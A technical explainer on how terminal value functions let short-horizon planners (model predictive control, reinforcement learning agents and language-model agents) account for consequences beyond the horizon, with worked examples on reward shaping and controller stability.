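# How terminal value functions shape short-horizon planning

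## What is a terminal value function, and why does a planner that looks only a few steps ahead need one?

A terminal value function estimates how much reward or cost will follow the last state of a plan. Robots, chemical plant controllers, game-playing programs and, more recently, agents built on language models often choose actions by predicting where several courses of action would lead. They can predict only a limited number of steps, because each further step adds computation and the predictions get worse. The task usually goes on for much longer, so the planner needs a terminal value to account for what happens after the plan ends.

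According to Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, researchers in optimal control and operations research used planning over a short rolling horizon with an approximate terminal cost in the 1960s and 1970s. Chemical engineers arrived at the idea in the same period and called it model predictive control, or MPC. The method suited chemical plants, according to Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, because the optimisation could explicitly respect safety limits such as maximum temperatures, and because the processes ran slowly enough for the computers of the day to keep up.

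### A driver, and some notation

For a driver who can see only 200 metres of road ahead, the *state*, $s$, is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next: the car's position, speed and lane, and the traffic around it. An *action*, $a$, is what the driver does over the next stretch, such as braking or changing lane. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state ("keep two seconds behind the car in front"), and a *model*, $f$, predicts the next state from the current state and action.

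Each step earns a *reward*, $r(s,a)$. For the driver, the reward is minus the number of seconds the step takes, with a very large penalty for a crash. Control engineers prefer to minimise a *stage cost*, which is the reward with its sign reversed. The *discount factor*, $\gamma$ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. If gamma is 0.9, a second lost five steps from now counts as much as 0.59 seconds lost now. Bertsekas notes that MPC usually sets gamma to 1, so a reward counts the same however late it comes.

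Real driving software looks much like this. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues, 2026) describes a truck by its position, lane, speed and a counter that keeps it from changing lanes too often. Each action combines an acceleration with an instruction to move left, move right or stay in its lane.

The *value function* of a policy gives, for each state, the total discounted reward that follows from there under that policy. The true optimal value, $V^*(s)$, is the total that follows from acting optimally for ever. It obeys the *Bellman equation*:

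$$V^*(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, V^*(f(s,a)) \,\big]$$

The best total reward from a state is the highest available sum of one step's reward and the discounted best total from the state that step leads to. If the next state depends on chance, the second term is an average over the possible next states.

### Plan, act, observe, replan

The driver cannot plan the whole trip, so the plan covers $H$ steps, the *horizon*. Starting from the present state $s_0$, the planner looks for the actions that maximise

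$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, r(s_k,a_k) \;+\; \gamma^H\, \hat V(s_H), \qquad s_{k+1}=f(s_k,a_k).$$

The sum is the reward collected within the horizon. $\hat V(s_H)$ is the terminal value of the state where the plan stops, and it is multiplied by $\gamma^H$ because that state is $H$ steps away.

The planner then carries out only the first action. In the cycle Lee (2026) describes in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, the planner estimates the current state, solves the $H$-step problem from it, applies the first action, then takes new measurements and starts over. It discards the later actions, which were only predictions, so that it can use new information at every step.

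Now suppose the driver comes to a fork, cuts the road into stretches of 100 metres and plans two of them, so that $H=2$. On the left-hand road each stretch takes 5 seconds. On the right a tractor holds everyone up and each stretch takes 10. Out of sight, the left-hand road runs into a closed level crossing, and the true optimal value at the end of the visible part is −300. On the right the tractor soon turns off, and the value is −60. With gamma at 0.9:

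| Road | Reward within 200 metres | Discounted terminal value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −5 + 0.9 × (−5) = −9.5 | 0.81 × (−300) = −243 | −252.5 |
| Right | −10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −19 | 0.81 × (−60) = −48.6 | −67.6 |

Suppose two drivers can see equally far ahead. The one who uses a terminal value of zero compares −9.5 with −19 and goes left, while the one who knows the road compares the totals, which include the road beyond what they can see, and goes right.

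Replanning does not help the first driver, because by the time a new stretch of road comes into view after 100 metres, the fork is already behind. Driving too fast can cause the same problem. A car that brakes at $a$ metres per second squared from speed $v$ needs $v^2/2a$ metres to stop, so at 30 metres per second on a wet road, braking at 2, it needs 225 metres. If a stationary queue appears at the edge of a 200-metre view, no new plan can stop the car in time. Gammelli and colleagues use a case of this kind, a car that brakes too late because its horizon is too short, to show how MPC can bring a system into a state with no acceptable continuation. A terminal value that penalised reaching the edge of the visible road too fast would have slowed the car earlier.

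### With the right terminal value, one step is enough

Suppose that the terminal value is $V^*$ itself, and that the planner looks just one step ahead. It picks the action that maximises $r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(f(s,a))$. That is exactly the bracket in the Bellman equation, so the chosen action attains the maximum there, and

$$V^*(s_0) = r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, V^*(s_1).$$

At $s_1$ the planner does the same again, which gives $V^*(s_1) = r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma V^*(s_2)$. Substituting this in, and repeating $T$ times in all,

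$$V^*(s_0) = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k\, r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^T\, V^*(s_T).$$

If rewards are bounded and $\gamma < 1$, the last term goes to zero as $T$ grows. The planner's total discounted reward over an infinite horizon is therefore $V^*(s_0)$, which is by definition the most any policy can collect.

Longer horizons reduce to this case. By the Bellman equation, the best choice at the last step is worth $V^*(s_{H-1})$, whatever the earlier steps were. An $H$-step problem that ends in $V^*$ is therefore the same as an $(H-1)$-step problem that ends in $V^*$, and so on down to a single step. One stretch past the fork, for example, the true value is −5 + 0.9 × (−300) = −275 on the left and −10 + 0.9 × (−60) = −64 on the right. A one-step planner at the fork computes −5 + 0.9 × (−275) = −252.5 and −10 + 0.9 × (−64) = −67.6, the same totals as before.

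Engineers can write $V^*$ down for linear systems with quadratic costs and no constraints. Let $x$ be the driver's distance in metres from the middle of the lane and $u$ the sideways correction over the next stretch, so that the new distance is $x+u$. Suppose the cost of each stretch is $x^2+u^2$, with no discounting. The optimal cost from $x$ onwards is then about $1.618x^2$. A one-step planner with that as its terminal cost corrects 0.618 of the error at each stretch, which is the best policy for an endless road. (Gamma is 1 here, but the last term in the proof still vanishes because the error shrinks to zero.) With a terminal cost of zero, the same planner makes no corrections, because a correction adds $u^2$ to the cost now and all of its benefit falls after the horizon. Lee works through a similar example, in which the error grows if nobody corrects it, and states the general result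 that for any system of this kind, MPC with the right terminal cost reproduces the infinite-horizon optimum at any horizon of one step or more.

All this assumes that the planner and $V^*$ refer to the same problem. Hamze and colleagues, who give the result for any horizon of one step or more, point out that the discount factor must be the same inside the horizon, on the terminal value and in the definition of $V^*$. They also exclude constraints beyond the horizon, because they cannot compute the exact cost there. In principle, $V^*$ can account for constraints if forbidden states carry an infinite cost. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) allow for this in the definitions in their survey of the two fields, *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*.

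*Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that, under some conditions, a planner with $V^*$ as terminal cost still produces the optimal policy even if its model is wrong, provided that the designer modifies the stage cost to compensate. For every state and action, the modified cost has to make up the difference between what the model predicts and what really follows. Nobody knows this difference in advance, so the modified cost has to be learned from data.

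In a random world, a longer plan can be worse than a shorter one, even with a perfect terminal value. MPC in its most common form, as Reiter and colleagues describe it, plans a fixed sequence of actions through a model with no randomness, while an optimal policy reacts to events as they happen. Even with the right probabilities, a planner that fixes all $H$ actions in advance will undervalue an action that is useful because it leaves room to react. A one-step planner that averages correctly over the next state avoids this error because $V^*$ already accounts for all later reactions.

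A planner with a short horizon is myopic only when its terminal value omits or misjudges later consequences of its current actions. Finding $V^*$ amounts to solving the whole problem, which is infeasible for most large problems. Planners in practice therefore use an approximation, and its quality determines how short their horizon can be without leading to poor decisions.

The terminal value function can greatly affect how well a short-horizon planner performs. *GP–RL–MPC* (2026) compares two controllers with the same horizon, model, stage cost and constraints, but one uses a learned terminal cost and the other sets it to zero. The learned cost cut the tracking-error score by 77 to 86 per cent across five runs, and by about 80 per cent on average. This comparison isolates the effect of the terminal cost, but only for one control task and one horizon.

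A second experiment, on the reinforcement learning system TD-MPC2, is harder to interpret. TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) plans three steps ahead with a learned world model and adds a learned value at the end. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) removed the system's learned reward, value and policy and planned on its predicted dynamics alone. A simple reaching task still needed only one step of lookahead, but swinging up a pendulum, or a pole on a cart, needed a longer horizon. The planner still matched the original controller where the learned dynamics were accurate. But when the system had learned these two tasks from images, its predictions drifted over the longer horizon and the reward dropped sharply. Because the experiment removed the learned policy along with the value, we can't attribute the success of the short horizon to the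 terminal value alone.

### What goes into the slot

Control engineers add a terminal cost so that an optimisation small enough to finish between two control moves still accounts for what comes later. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a learned value estimates the rewards that come after planning with the model stops. Language-model agents predict the outcomes of untried actions and use a score from a language model to choose which action to take.

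The simplest terminal value function assigns zero to every state. Reiter and colleagues call this a widely used choice. It is defensible when the horizon is long, because the quality of the terminal cost matters less the further away it is. But a longer horizon also means a larger optimisation at every step.

The terminal cost can also be designed by hand. It may be a penalty that the designer tunes until the behaviour looks right, or one chosen to keep the system stable. Near a steady state, engineers often replace the true dynamics with a linear approximation, solve that simpler problem exactly and use its cost, as in the lane example. Sometimes the hand-designed terminal cost is the entire objective. In *LaLa-World* (2026), which tests learned world models on robot planning, the planner scores each candidate sequence only by the squared distance between the last predicted state and the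 goal, both in the model's internal representation.

A third possibility is to simulate a default policy from the end of the plan onwards and add up its cost. Bertsekas calls this *rollout*. For the driver, this means estimating how long the rest of the trip would take if, from the edge of the visible road, the car stayed in its lane and followed the traffic. The estimate is usually too pessimistic, since the driver will replan and do better, but if the simulation is accurate, it is the true travel time for a policy the driver could follow. The drawback is computing time, because the planner needs a simulation for every end state it considers. A 1996 version of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, stopped its simulations early and used a neural network to estimate the value of the position reached.

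A network can also estimate the terminal value without any simulation. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, evaluates the positions at the end of its search this way, and Bertsekas notes that its architecture is very close to that of MPC. *MODIP* (2026), a method for improving robot policies that generate their actions by gradually removing noise, uses a network that values the final state alone. This is faster because the usual alternative, which values a state together with the policy's next action, would have to run the whole noise-removal process for every candidate plan. Hamze and colleagues compared three terminal values in simulated highway traffic: zero, a rollout estimate and a network trained beforehand by reinforcement learning. The network, paired with a planner that looked three steps ahead, gave no collisions and the lowest cost of any configuration.

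Language-model agents use the loosest version of a terminal value function. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for text-based household and science tasks. It proposes a handful of actions, predicts the next observation for each, and has a language model rate every predicted outcome from 0 to 100, with lower numbers meaning more useful for the goal. The agent uses these ratings to help choose one action, carries it out, and repeats the cycle. It looks only one step ahead, which the researchers chose partly to save computation, so only the rating or the models that propose and select actions can take the rest of the task into account. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) mentions two agents that divide the work differently. WebDreamer simulates each candidate action with a language model and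 has a scorer rank the results, and WMA trains a separate world model and passes its predictions to a value function.

A rating of this kind takes the place of $\hat V$ in the objective, but it is not strictly an estimate of $V^*$. The evaluator in Lu and colleagues' agent bases its rating on expected progress, the information an action would yield and whether the prediction fits the evidence. Nobody has defined a rating of 40 as a sum of future rewards, discounted or otherwise, so the proof above does not guarantee how an agent that follows such ratings will behave.

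## How much of a decision does the terminal value carry?

Suppose a task gives the same reward $r$ at every step forever. The total discounted value is $r/(1-\gamma)$. Rewards after the first $H$ steps contribute $\gamma^H r/(1-\gamma)$ to that total, so the share of the value that lies beyond the horizon is $\gamma^H$.

| Discount factor | $H=3$ | $H=5$ | $H=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 86% | 77% | 0.6% |
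| 0.99 | 97% | 95% | 37% |
| 0.995 | 98.5% | 97.5% | 61% |

If rewards are constant and the discount factor is 0.99, a planner needs a 69-step horizon to capture half of the total value. TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead. Hansen and colleagues set its discount factor to $1-5/T$, where $T$ is the expected number of steps in an episode, and keep it between 0.95 and 0.995. On DMControl, a collection of simulated robot tasks with 500-step episodes, this gives 0.99, so with constant rewards 97 per cent of the total would come from the terminal value. Across the permitted range, that share runs from 86 to 98.5 per cent.

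These figures hold only for constant rewards. With a three-step horizon, all of the value lies beyond the horizon if the only reward comes on reaching a goal ten steps away, and none does if the last reward comes at the second step.

### Why a share of the value is not a share of the decision

If every action earns the same constant reward, there is nothing to decide. The terminal value may make up 97 per cent of the total, but it has no effect on what the planner does.

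The lane-keeping example from the previous section shows the opposite. The best one-step plan takes the car from $x$ metres off centre to $0.382x$. Of the total cost of $1.618x^2$, the step itself accounts for $1.382x^2$ and the terminal cost for only $0.236x^2$, or about 15 per cent. Yet without the terminal cost, the planner makes no correction.

What matters is how the terminal value differs between the end states the planner can reach. Take two plans, with $\gamma^H = 0.95$. Plan A earns 10 within the horizon and ends in a state worth 50. Plan B earns 12 and ends in a state worth 45. The planner's totals depend on the values it uses:

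| Terminal values | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (50 and 45) | 57.5 | 54.75 | A |
| B's end state 2.9 too high | 57.5 | 57.505 | B |
| Both end states 1,000 too high | 1,007.5 | 1,004.75 | A |
| Both set to zero | 10 | 12 | B |

An error of 2.9 in one of the two values reverses the decision, while the same error of 1,000 in both leaves the gap at 2.75. Errors at states that no plan can reach within the horizon also have no effect on this decision.

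To state the condition in general, let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the discounted rewards within the horizon, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ the end states. With correct values, A leads by

$$D = R_A - R_B + \gamma^H\,[\,V^*(s_A) - V^*(s_B)\,].$$

Write $e(s) = \hat V(s) - V^*(s)$ for the error at a state. The planner wrongly switches to B when

$$\gamma^H\,[\,e(s_B) - e(s_A)\,] > D.$$

In the example, the errors must differ by more than $2.75/0.95$, or about 2.89. If there are many plans, the planner does not choose the best one if any other plan meets this condition.

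A designer rarely knows the error at each state, but may know that it never exceeds some $\varepsilon$. The worst case is an overestimate of $\varepsilon$ at B's end state and an underestimate of $\varepsilon$ at A's, so these errors cannot change the choice if $D > 2\gamma^H\varepsilon$. In the example, this allows errors of up to 1.44, about 3 per cent of either value. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) uses a condition of the same form for planners that look one step ahead with a learned value. Errors of size $\Lambda$ in the scores can change the choice only where the best action's score exceeds the runner-up's by at most $2\Lambda$.

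This lead, the *action gap*, also determines how much value a mistake loses. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that a smaller gap makes two actions easier to confuse but reduces the loss from confusing them. Choosing B in the example loses 2.75 if the planner acts optimally afterwards, but losses can build up if it repeats such mistakes at every step.

The rule about constants holds only if the same constant applies to every end state, including those in which the task is over. Suppose a third plan, C, finishes the task within the horizon, earns 60 and leaves nothing more to earn. With correct values, C beats A by 2.5. If the planner overvalues every unfinished state by 1,000 but correctly gives the finished state zero, A scores 1,007.5 against C's 60, and the planner will put off finishing for as long as it can. A similar problem arises if the planner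 compares plans of different lengths, because it discounts the constant by different amounts.

Large errors in learned values are common. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the rewards its learned policy collected, and found an overestimate of 231 per cent on a task in which a simulated dog must trot. They note that TD-MPC2 does well on some tasks despite large overestimates, and attribute this to its lookahead, which makes the result less sensitive to value errors. Another possible reason is that many end states share much of the same overestimate. Their measurement is an average over starting states, so it can't distinguish errors that end states share from errors that differ between them. Distinguishing them would require altering the terminal values and checking whether the planner's choices change.

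Language models can have the reverse problem, giving scores that look reasonable but hardly differ between actions. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), models scored individual actions from 462 recorded attempts at ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. When asked whether the task would succeed after the action, they gave an average score of 0.632 to actions that achieved a subgoal and 0.577 to actions that changed nothing. Within the same attempt, the difference between the two kinds of action was 0.05 for this question and 0.36 when the models were asked whether the action had helped.

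An agent that ranked actions by the first score could confuse a useful action with a useless one if each score were off by 0.03. The narrow spread may still be accurate, because a wasted step barely lowers the true chance of success when the agent can easily make up for it. The models scored actions already taken, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how well they would guide a planner.

### Zero is a judgement too

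In the last row of the table, both end states have a value of zero, and the planner chooses B because it earns 12 rather than 10. Giving both states a value of 50, or 1,000, would lead to the same choice. A designer who leaves out the terminal value is therefore assuming that all reachable end states are equally good. That assumption is correct if the task itself ends at step $H$, but it was badly wrong for the driver at the fork.

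PETS is a planner that predicts outcomes with a group of learned models. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it has no terminal value and must extend its horizon to account for distant rewards, which exposes it to prediction errors that compound over long plans.

Lowering the discount factor is a less obvious way to make the same assumption. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) replaces $\gamma$ with a smaller number $\lambda\gamma$ and adds $(1-\lambda)\gamma\,h(s')$ to each reward, where $s'$ is the next state and $h$ is a guess at $V^*$. This has the same effect as stopping the plan with probability $1-\lambda$ after each step and using $h$ as the terminal value. If $h$ is zero, only the lower discount factor remains.

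They illustrate this with a chain of ten states in which the best policy always moves right. With $h$ at zero, halving the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.45 produced a myopic policy. At the lower discount factor, setting $h$ to the myopic policy's value function did not lead to the best policy, but setting it to the value function of a policy that moved at random did. The random policy earned even less than the myopic one from the starting state, so its value function was a worse estimate of $V^*$ there. It worked because its values followed the same trend along the chain as $V^*$.

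### Bonuses that act as a terminal value

Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add bonuses to the reward to speed up learning, for instance a small payment for moving towards a goal. A careless bonus can change which behaviour is best, because the agent may be able to collect it again and again by going round in a circle. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell published a way to avoid this, *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, the *potential*, that is high for promising states, and adds

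$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states their theorem: in a discounted problem without end, such bonuses leave the set of optimal policies unchanged. No other bonus that depends only on the transition can guarantee this in every environment, apart from rescaling the reward.

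The proof adds up the bonuses along a path. Over two steps they come to

$$\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma\,[\,\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\,] = \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent receives $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ for entering $s_1$ and pays the same amount back on leaving it. Every intermediate state cancels in this way, so over $H$ steps

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\,[\,\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\,] = \gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0).$$

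If $\Phi$ is bounded and $\gamma<1$, the first term on the right goes to zero as $H$ grows. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect which policy is best.

For a planner that stops after $H$ steps, the first term remains. The planner receives the bonus for entering the last state, but the repayment would fall on the next step, outside the plan. It therefore maximises

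$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0).$$

All plans start from $s_0$, so the last term is the same for every plan and doesn't affect the choice. The rest is the usual objective with $\Phi$ as the terminal value. If the planner already has a terminal value $\hat V$, the bonuses change it to $\hat V + \Phi$. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, prove the equivalence in both directions for every finite horizon, so any terminal value also has a matching set of bonuses.

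A bonus that leaves the optimal policy for the infinite problem unchanged can therefore change a short-horizon planner's decision. Suppose the planner in the earlier example has the correct terminal values and chooses A. If its designer then adds such a bonus, from a potential that is 2.9 higher at B's end state than at A's, the planner chooses B instead.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013) shows that such bonuses can also correct a planner. In RockSample, a standard test problem, an agent moves around a grid, checks rocks of unknown quality and decides which to sample. It earns 10 for sampling a good rock or leaving the grid, and loses 10 for sampling a bad rock. Without bonuses, a short-horizon planner took the certain 10 for leaving whenever it could and missed the rewards from further rocks. Adding bonuses from a potential that favoured finding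 out about the rocks before leaving considerably raised the total reward, not counting the bonuses themselves. All three potentials in the experiment helped at the shortest horizons, but the researchers had designed each one with the task in mind.

How long must a horizon be before the bonuses stop mattering? Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that the best policy stays the best if

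$$\gamma^H\left(\Phi_{\max} + \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\right) < \text{the gap between the best and second-best policies},$$

where potentials lie between 0 and $\Phi_{\max}$, and rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$. This is a flip condition for whole policies. The first term in the brackets covers the bonus left over at the end, and the second covers the rewards that the horizon cuts off. With gamma at 0.99, rewards of up to 1, potentials of up to 100 and a gap of 1, the condition requires 528 steps. It is a worst-case guarantee, so a much shorter horizon may be enough in practice. For tasks that consist of reaching a goal, they prove that the bonuses preserve the order of all policies that get there within $H$ steps.

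Bahrpeyma and Canonaco et al. both credit Grześ (2017) with another remedy, which removes the leftover term by setting the potential to zero at the last state of every trajectory. This makes sense for a learner whose episodes really end there. In a planner that stops in the middle of a task, it removes the bonuses' entire effect on the choice and leaves the planner with its original terminal value, which may be zero.

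Learners and planners also differ in how long the potential affects them. Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for several standard learning algorithms, potential-based bonuses lead to the same updates as starting the value estimates at $\Phi$. Experience can gradually correct a poor starting estimate. A planner with a fixed potential keeps adding $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)$ at every decision, however much experience it has.

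The identity also lets a designer spread a terminal value over the steps of a plan. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) uses it to turn an expert's estimated future cost into a cost at each step. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) rewrites the MPC objective in the same way, and notes that the new version uses the value estimate at every step but is equivalent to the original. The rewriting alone therefore does not correct errors in the model.

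General rewards can do more than terminal values or potential-based bonuses. Sorg and colleagues give the example of two paths that start in the same state, pass through different states and end in the same place. A reward for one of the intermediate states can change which path scores higher, but a terminal value cannot, because it adds the same amount to both. They found that this extra freedom helps planners that estimate outcomes from a limited number of random samples, since errors then arise throughout the plan. It does not help a planner limited only by its horizon, because the correct terminal value already makes up for that.

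## When does a poor terminal cost make a controller unstable?

A controller that replans at every step can repeat its mistakes at every step. If it is meant to hold a system at a *set point*, such as a fixed temperature or an upright position, each mistake may leave the system further away than before, and the losses then grow without limit. Chen (2020) recalls in *Model Predictive Control with and without Terminal Weight* that some early MPC schemes were unstable in this way, which led to decades of research. The standard remedy is a condition on the terminal cost.

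Let $x$ be the deviation from the set point and $u$ the control action. The stage cost $\ell(x,u)$ is zero when $x=0$ and $u=0$, and positive whenever $x \neq 0$.

### Stability and Lyapunov functions

A set point is *asymptotically stable* if a system that starts close to it stays close and approaches it over time. *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (Pannek and Worthmann, 2011) combines both requirements into a single bound on the system's distance from the set point at every step. The bound is smaller for closer starts and shrinks to zero over time.

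Since nobody can follow every possible trajectory, engineers usually check stability with a *Lyapunov function*, which gives each state a number that is zero at the set point, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. The energy of a pendulum with friction behaves roughly this way, decreasing until the pendulum hangs still.

For MPC, the natural candidate for a Lyapunov function is $J^*(x)$, the cost of the best plan from $x$, but it isn't guaranteed to decrease. When the planner moves forward one step, the plan drops its first stage cost and adds a new step at the end, which may cost more than the one dropped. The classical condition on the terminal cost rules this out.

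### The classical condition and its proof

Write $F(x)$ for the terminal cost and $f(x,u)$ for the next state. The designer chooses a *terminal set* $\Omega$ around the set point and requires every plan to end inside it. For the states in $\Omega$ there must be some *local controller* $\kappa$, a simple rule that respects all the constraints, keeps the system in $\Omega$, and satisfies

$$F\big(f(x,\kappa(x))\big) - F(x) \;\le\; -\,\ell(x,\kappa(x)).$$

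In words, one step of the local controller lowers the terminal cost by at least the stage cost of that step. *On the Stability of Constrained MPC Without Terminal Constraint* (Limon, Alamo and colleagues, 2006) takes $\Omega$ to be all the states where $F$ is below some level. The system then stays in $\Omega$ because $F$ falls. $F$ is called a *control Lyapunov function* if a suitable local controller exists for it.

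The proof compares two successive plans:

1. At $x_0$ the best plan has actions $u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}$ and ends at a state $x_H$ in $\Omega$. Its cost is $J^*(x_0)$.
2. The planner applies $u_0$ and the system moves to $x_1$, as predicted. The leftover actions $u_1,\dots,u_{H-1}$ still lead to $x_H$, but they make a plan of only $H-1$ steps.
3. To fill the last place, append the local controller's action $\kappa(x_H)$, which leads to a new end state $x_{H+1}$, also in $\Omega$.
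4. Compared with the old plan, this candidate has lost the first stage cost, gained one at the end, and exchanged $F(x_H)$ for $F(x_{H+1})$. Its cost is

$$J^*(x_0) - \ell(x_0,u_0) + \big[\,\ell(x_H,\kappa(x_H)) + F(x_{H+1}) - F(x_H)\,\big].$$

By the condition, the bracket is at most zero. The planner at $x_1$ may find something better than the candidate, but it will not choose anything worse, so

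$$J^*(x_1) \le J^*(x_0) - \ell(x_0,u_0).$$

The cost of the best plan therefore falls at each step by at least that step's stage cost, so the stage costs over all steps add up to at most $J^*(x_0)$. Because this sum is finite, the stage costs must shrink to zero, and with the usual stage costs $x$ then goes to zero as well.

The same candidate shows that if a feasible plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step, a property control engineers call *recursive feasibility*. The candidate's first $H-1$ actions satisfied the constraints in the old plan, and the appended action satisfies them because the local controller does. Without recursive feasibility, a planner can reach a state with no feasible plan, like the driver who saw the stationary queue too late.

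The local controller has to exist, but it never runs. $F$ can exceed the true optimal cost in $\Omega$ but cannot fall below it. If $F$ is zero at the set point, applying the condition repeatedly from a state in $\Omega$ shows that $F$ is at least the total cost of following the local controller forever, and so at least the optimal cost.

The proof also assumes that the system moves exactly where the model predicts.

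### One unstable system in numbers

Take a system with a single state,

$$x^+ = 2x + u, \qquad \ell(x,u) = x^2 + 10u^2,$$

where $x^+$ is the next state. Left alone, the deviation doubles at every step. Control is expensive: cancelling a deviation in one step takes $u=-2x$, which costs $40x^2$.

Suppose first that the terminal cost is zero. The planner then multiplies the deviation by a constant factor at each step, and that factor depends on the horizon:

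| Horizon | Closed-loop factor | A deviation of 1 after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 1.818 | 395 |
| 3 | 1.366 | 23 |
| 4 | 0.845 | 0.19 |

With one step, the planner makes no correction, for the same reason as in the lane example. With two steps, it counts one future deviation, which justifies only a weak correction. It needs four steps for its corrections to overcome the doubling, and even then the total cost is 60 per cent above the optimum.

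Now keep the horizon at one step and add a terminal cost $p\,x^2$. The planner minimises $10u^2 + p(2x+u)^2$, since the cost of the present state is already fixed. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u = -\frac{2p}{10+p}\,x, \qquad x^+ = \frac{20}{10+p}\,x.$$

Chen derives the same kind of factor for any system with one state. The deviation shrinks if $p$ is greater than 10 and grows if it is smaller. This threshold also explains the first table. By the argument in the opening section, a longer plan is equivalent to a one-step plan whose terminal cost is the best cost of the remaining steps. For horizons of one to four, that cost is 0, 1, 4.6 and 13.7 times $x^2$, so the weight first exceeds 10 at a horizon of four.

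The exact weight, the one that makes $p\,x^2$ the true optimal cost, solves

$$p = 1 + \frac{40p}{10+p},$$

which gives about 31.3. Here is what other weights do:

| Terminal weight $p$ | Closed-loop factor | Total cost compared with the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.33 | unlimited |
| 11 | 0.95 | 4.1 times |
| 20 | 0.67 | 1.08 times |
| 31.3 | 0.48 | equal |
| 100 | 0.18 | 1.12 times |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 1.28 times |

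The classical condition holds if $p$ is at least the right-hand side of the equation above, which happens at weights of 31.3 or more. Weights between 10 and 31.3 fail the condition but still give a stable controller, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. At a weight of 20, for instance, the cost of the best plan falls at each step by 82 per cent of the stage cost. The proof requires 100 per cent, but any fixed positive share is enough for stability.

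Chen proves a weaker stability condition that lets the first planned step make up for a shortfall at the end of the plan. Every controller that passes the classical test also passes this one. For a one-state system with a one-step horizon, a controller is stable if and only if it passes Chen's test.

When control is limited, the terminal set keeps the end of each plan within a range where a known control rule respects the limits. Suppose $u$ must lie between −1 and 1. No controller can then recover from a deviation of more than 1, because doubling adds more than 1 to the deviation and the control can remove at most 1. The optimal rule for the unlimited problem, $u=-1.516x$, respects the limits for deviations of up to 0.66, so that range can serve as the terminal set. A one-step planner can reach it from deviations of up to 0.83 and a four-step planner from up to 0.98. If every plan had to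 end exactly at zero, those figures would be 0.5 and 0.94. The proof requires every plan to end in the terminal set, which restricts where the controller can start. A longer horizon or a larger terminal set eases that restriction.

### Is a heavier terminal cost always safer?

In the example, it is much better to overestimate the terminal weight than to underestimate it. The system can become unstable if the weight is too low, whereas a weight that is too high at worst makes the planner cancel the whole deviation at once, at a total cost of $41x^2$, or 31 per cent above the optimum. This does not necessarily mean that a designer in doubt should choose a large weight.

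A two-state example from Chen shows why this can go wrong. An agent on a plane has the task of going home to the origin, and would drift there by itself if it did nothing:

$$x^+ = \begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.1\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}x + \begin{pmatrix}0.8\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}u.$$

A controller looks one step ahead and picks the action that will leave the agent closest to home. Repeating this drives the agent away from home, and the distance eventually grows by about 3 per cent a step.

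A large terminal weight can make the system unstable when control costs $u^2$ and the terminal cost is $p$ times the squared distance from home. At $p=0$, the controller does nothing and the agent drifts home. The system stays stable up to a weight of about 1.38 and is unstable at any higher weight.

Squared distance from home has the wrong shape to be this agent's terminal cost. At $(1,0)$ the squared distance is 1, and even the best action increases it to 1.10. Squared distance is therefore not a control Lyapunov function for this agent, and multiplying it by a constant doesn't make it one. A quadratic terminal cost that accounts for how the two coordinates affect each other could be one.

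If $F$ satisfies the decrease condition, giving it more weight is safe. Any larger multiple also satisfies the condition, because multiplication increases the fall in terminal cost and leaves the stage cost unchanged. Limon and colleagues use this to drop the explicit constraint that plans end in a terminal set $\Omega$. They show that a plan that ends outside $\Omega$ can't have passed through it earlier, so each step costs at least some minimum amount $d$. The best plan must therefore end inside $\Omega$ if its total cost is low enough. Giving the terminal cost more weight enlarges the region of starting states for which this works.

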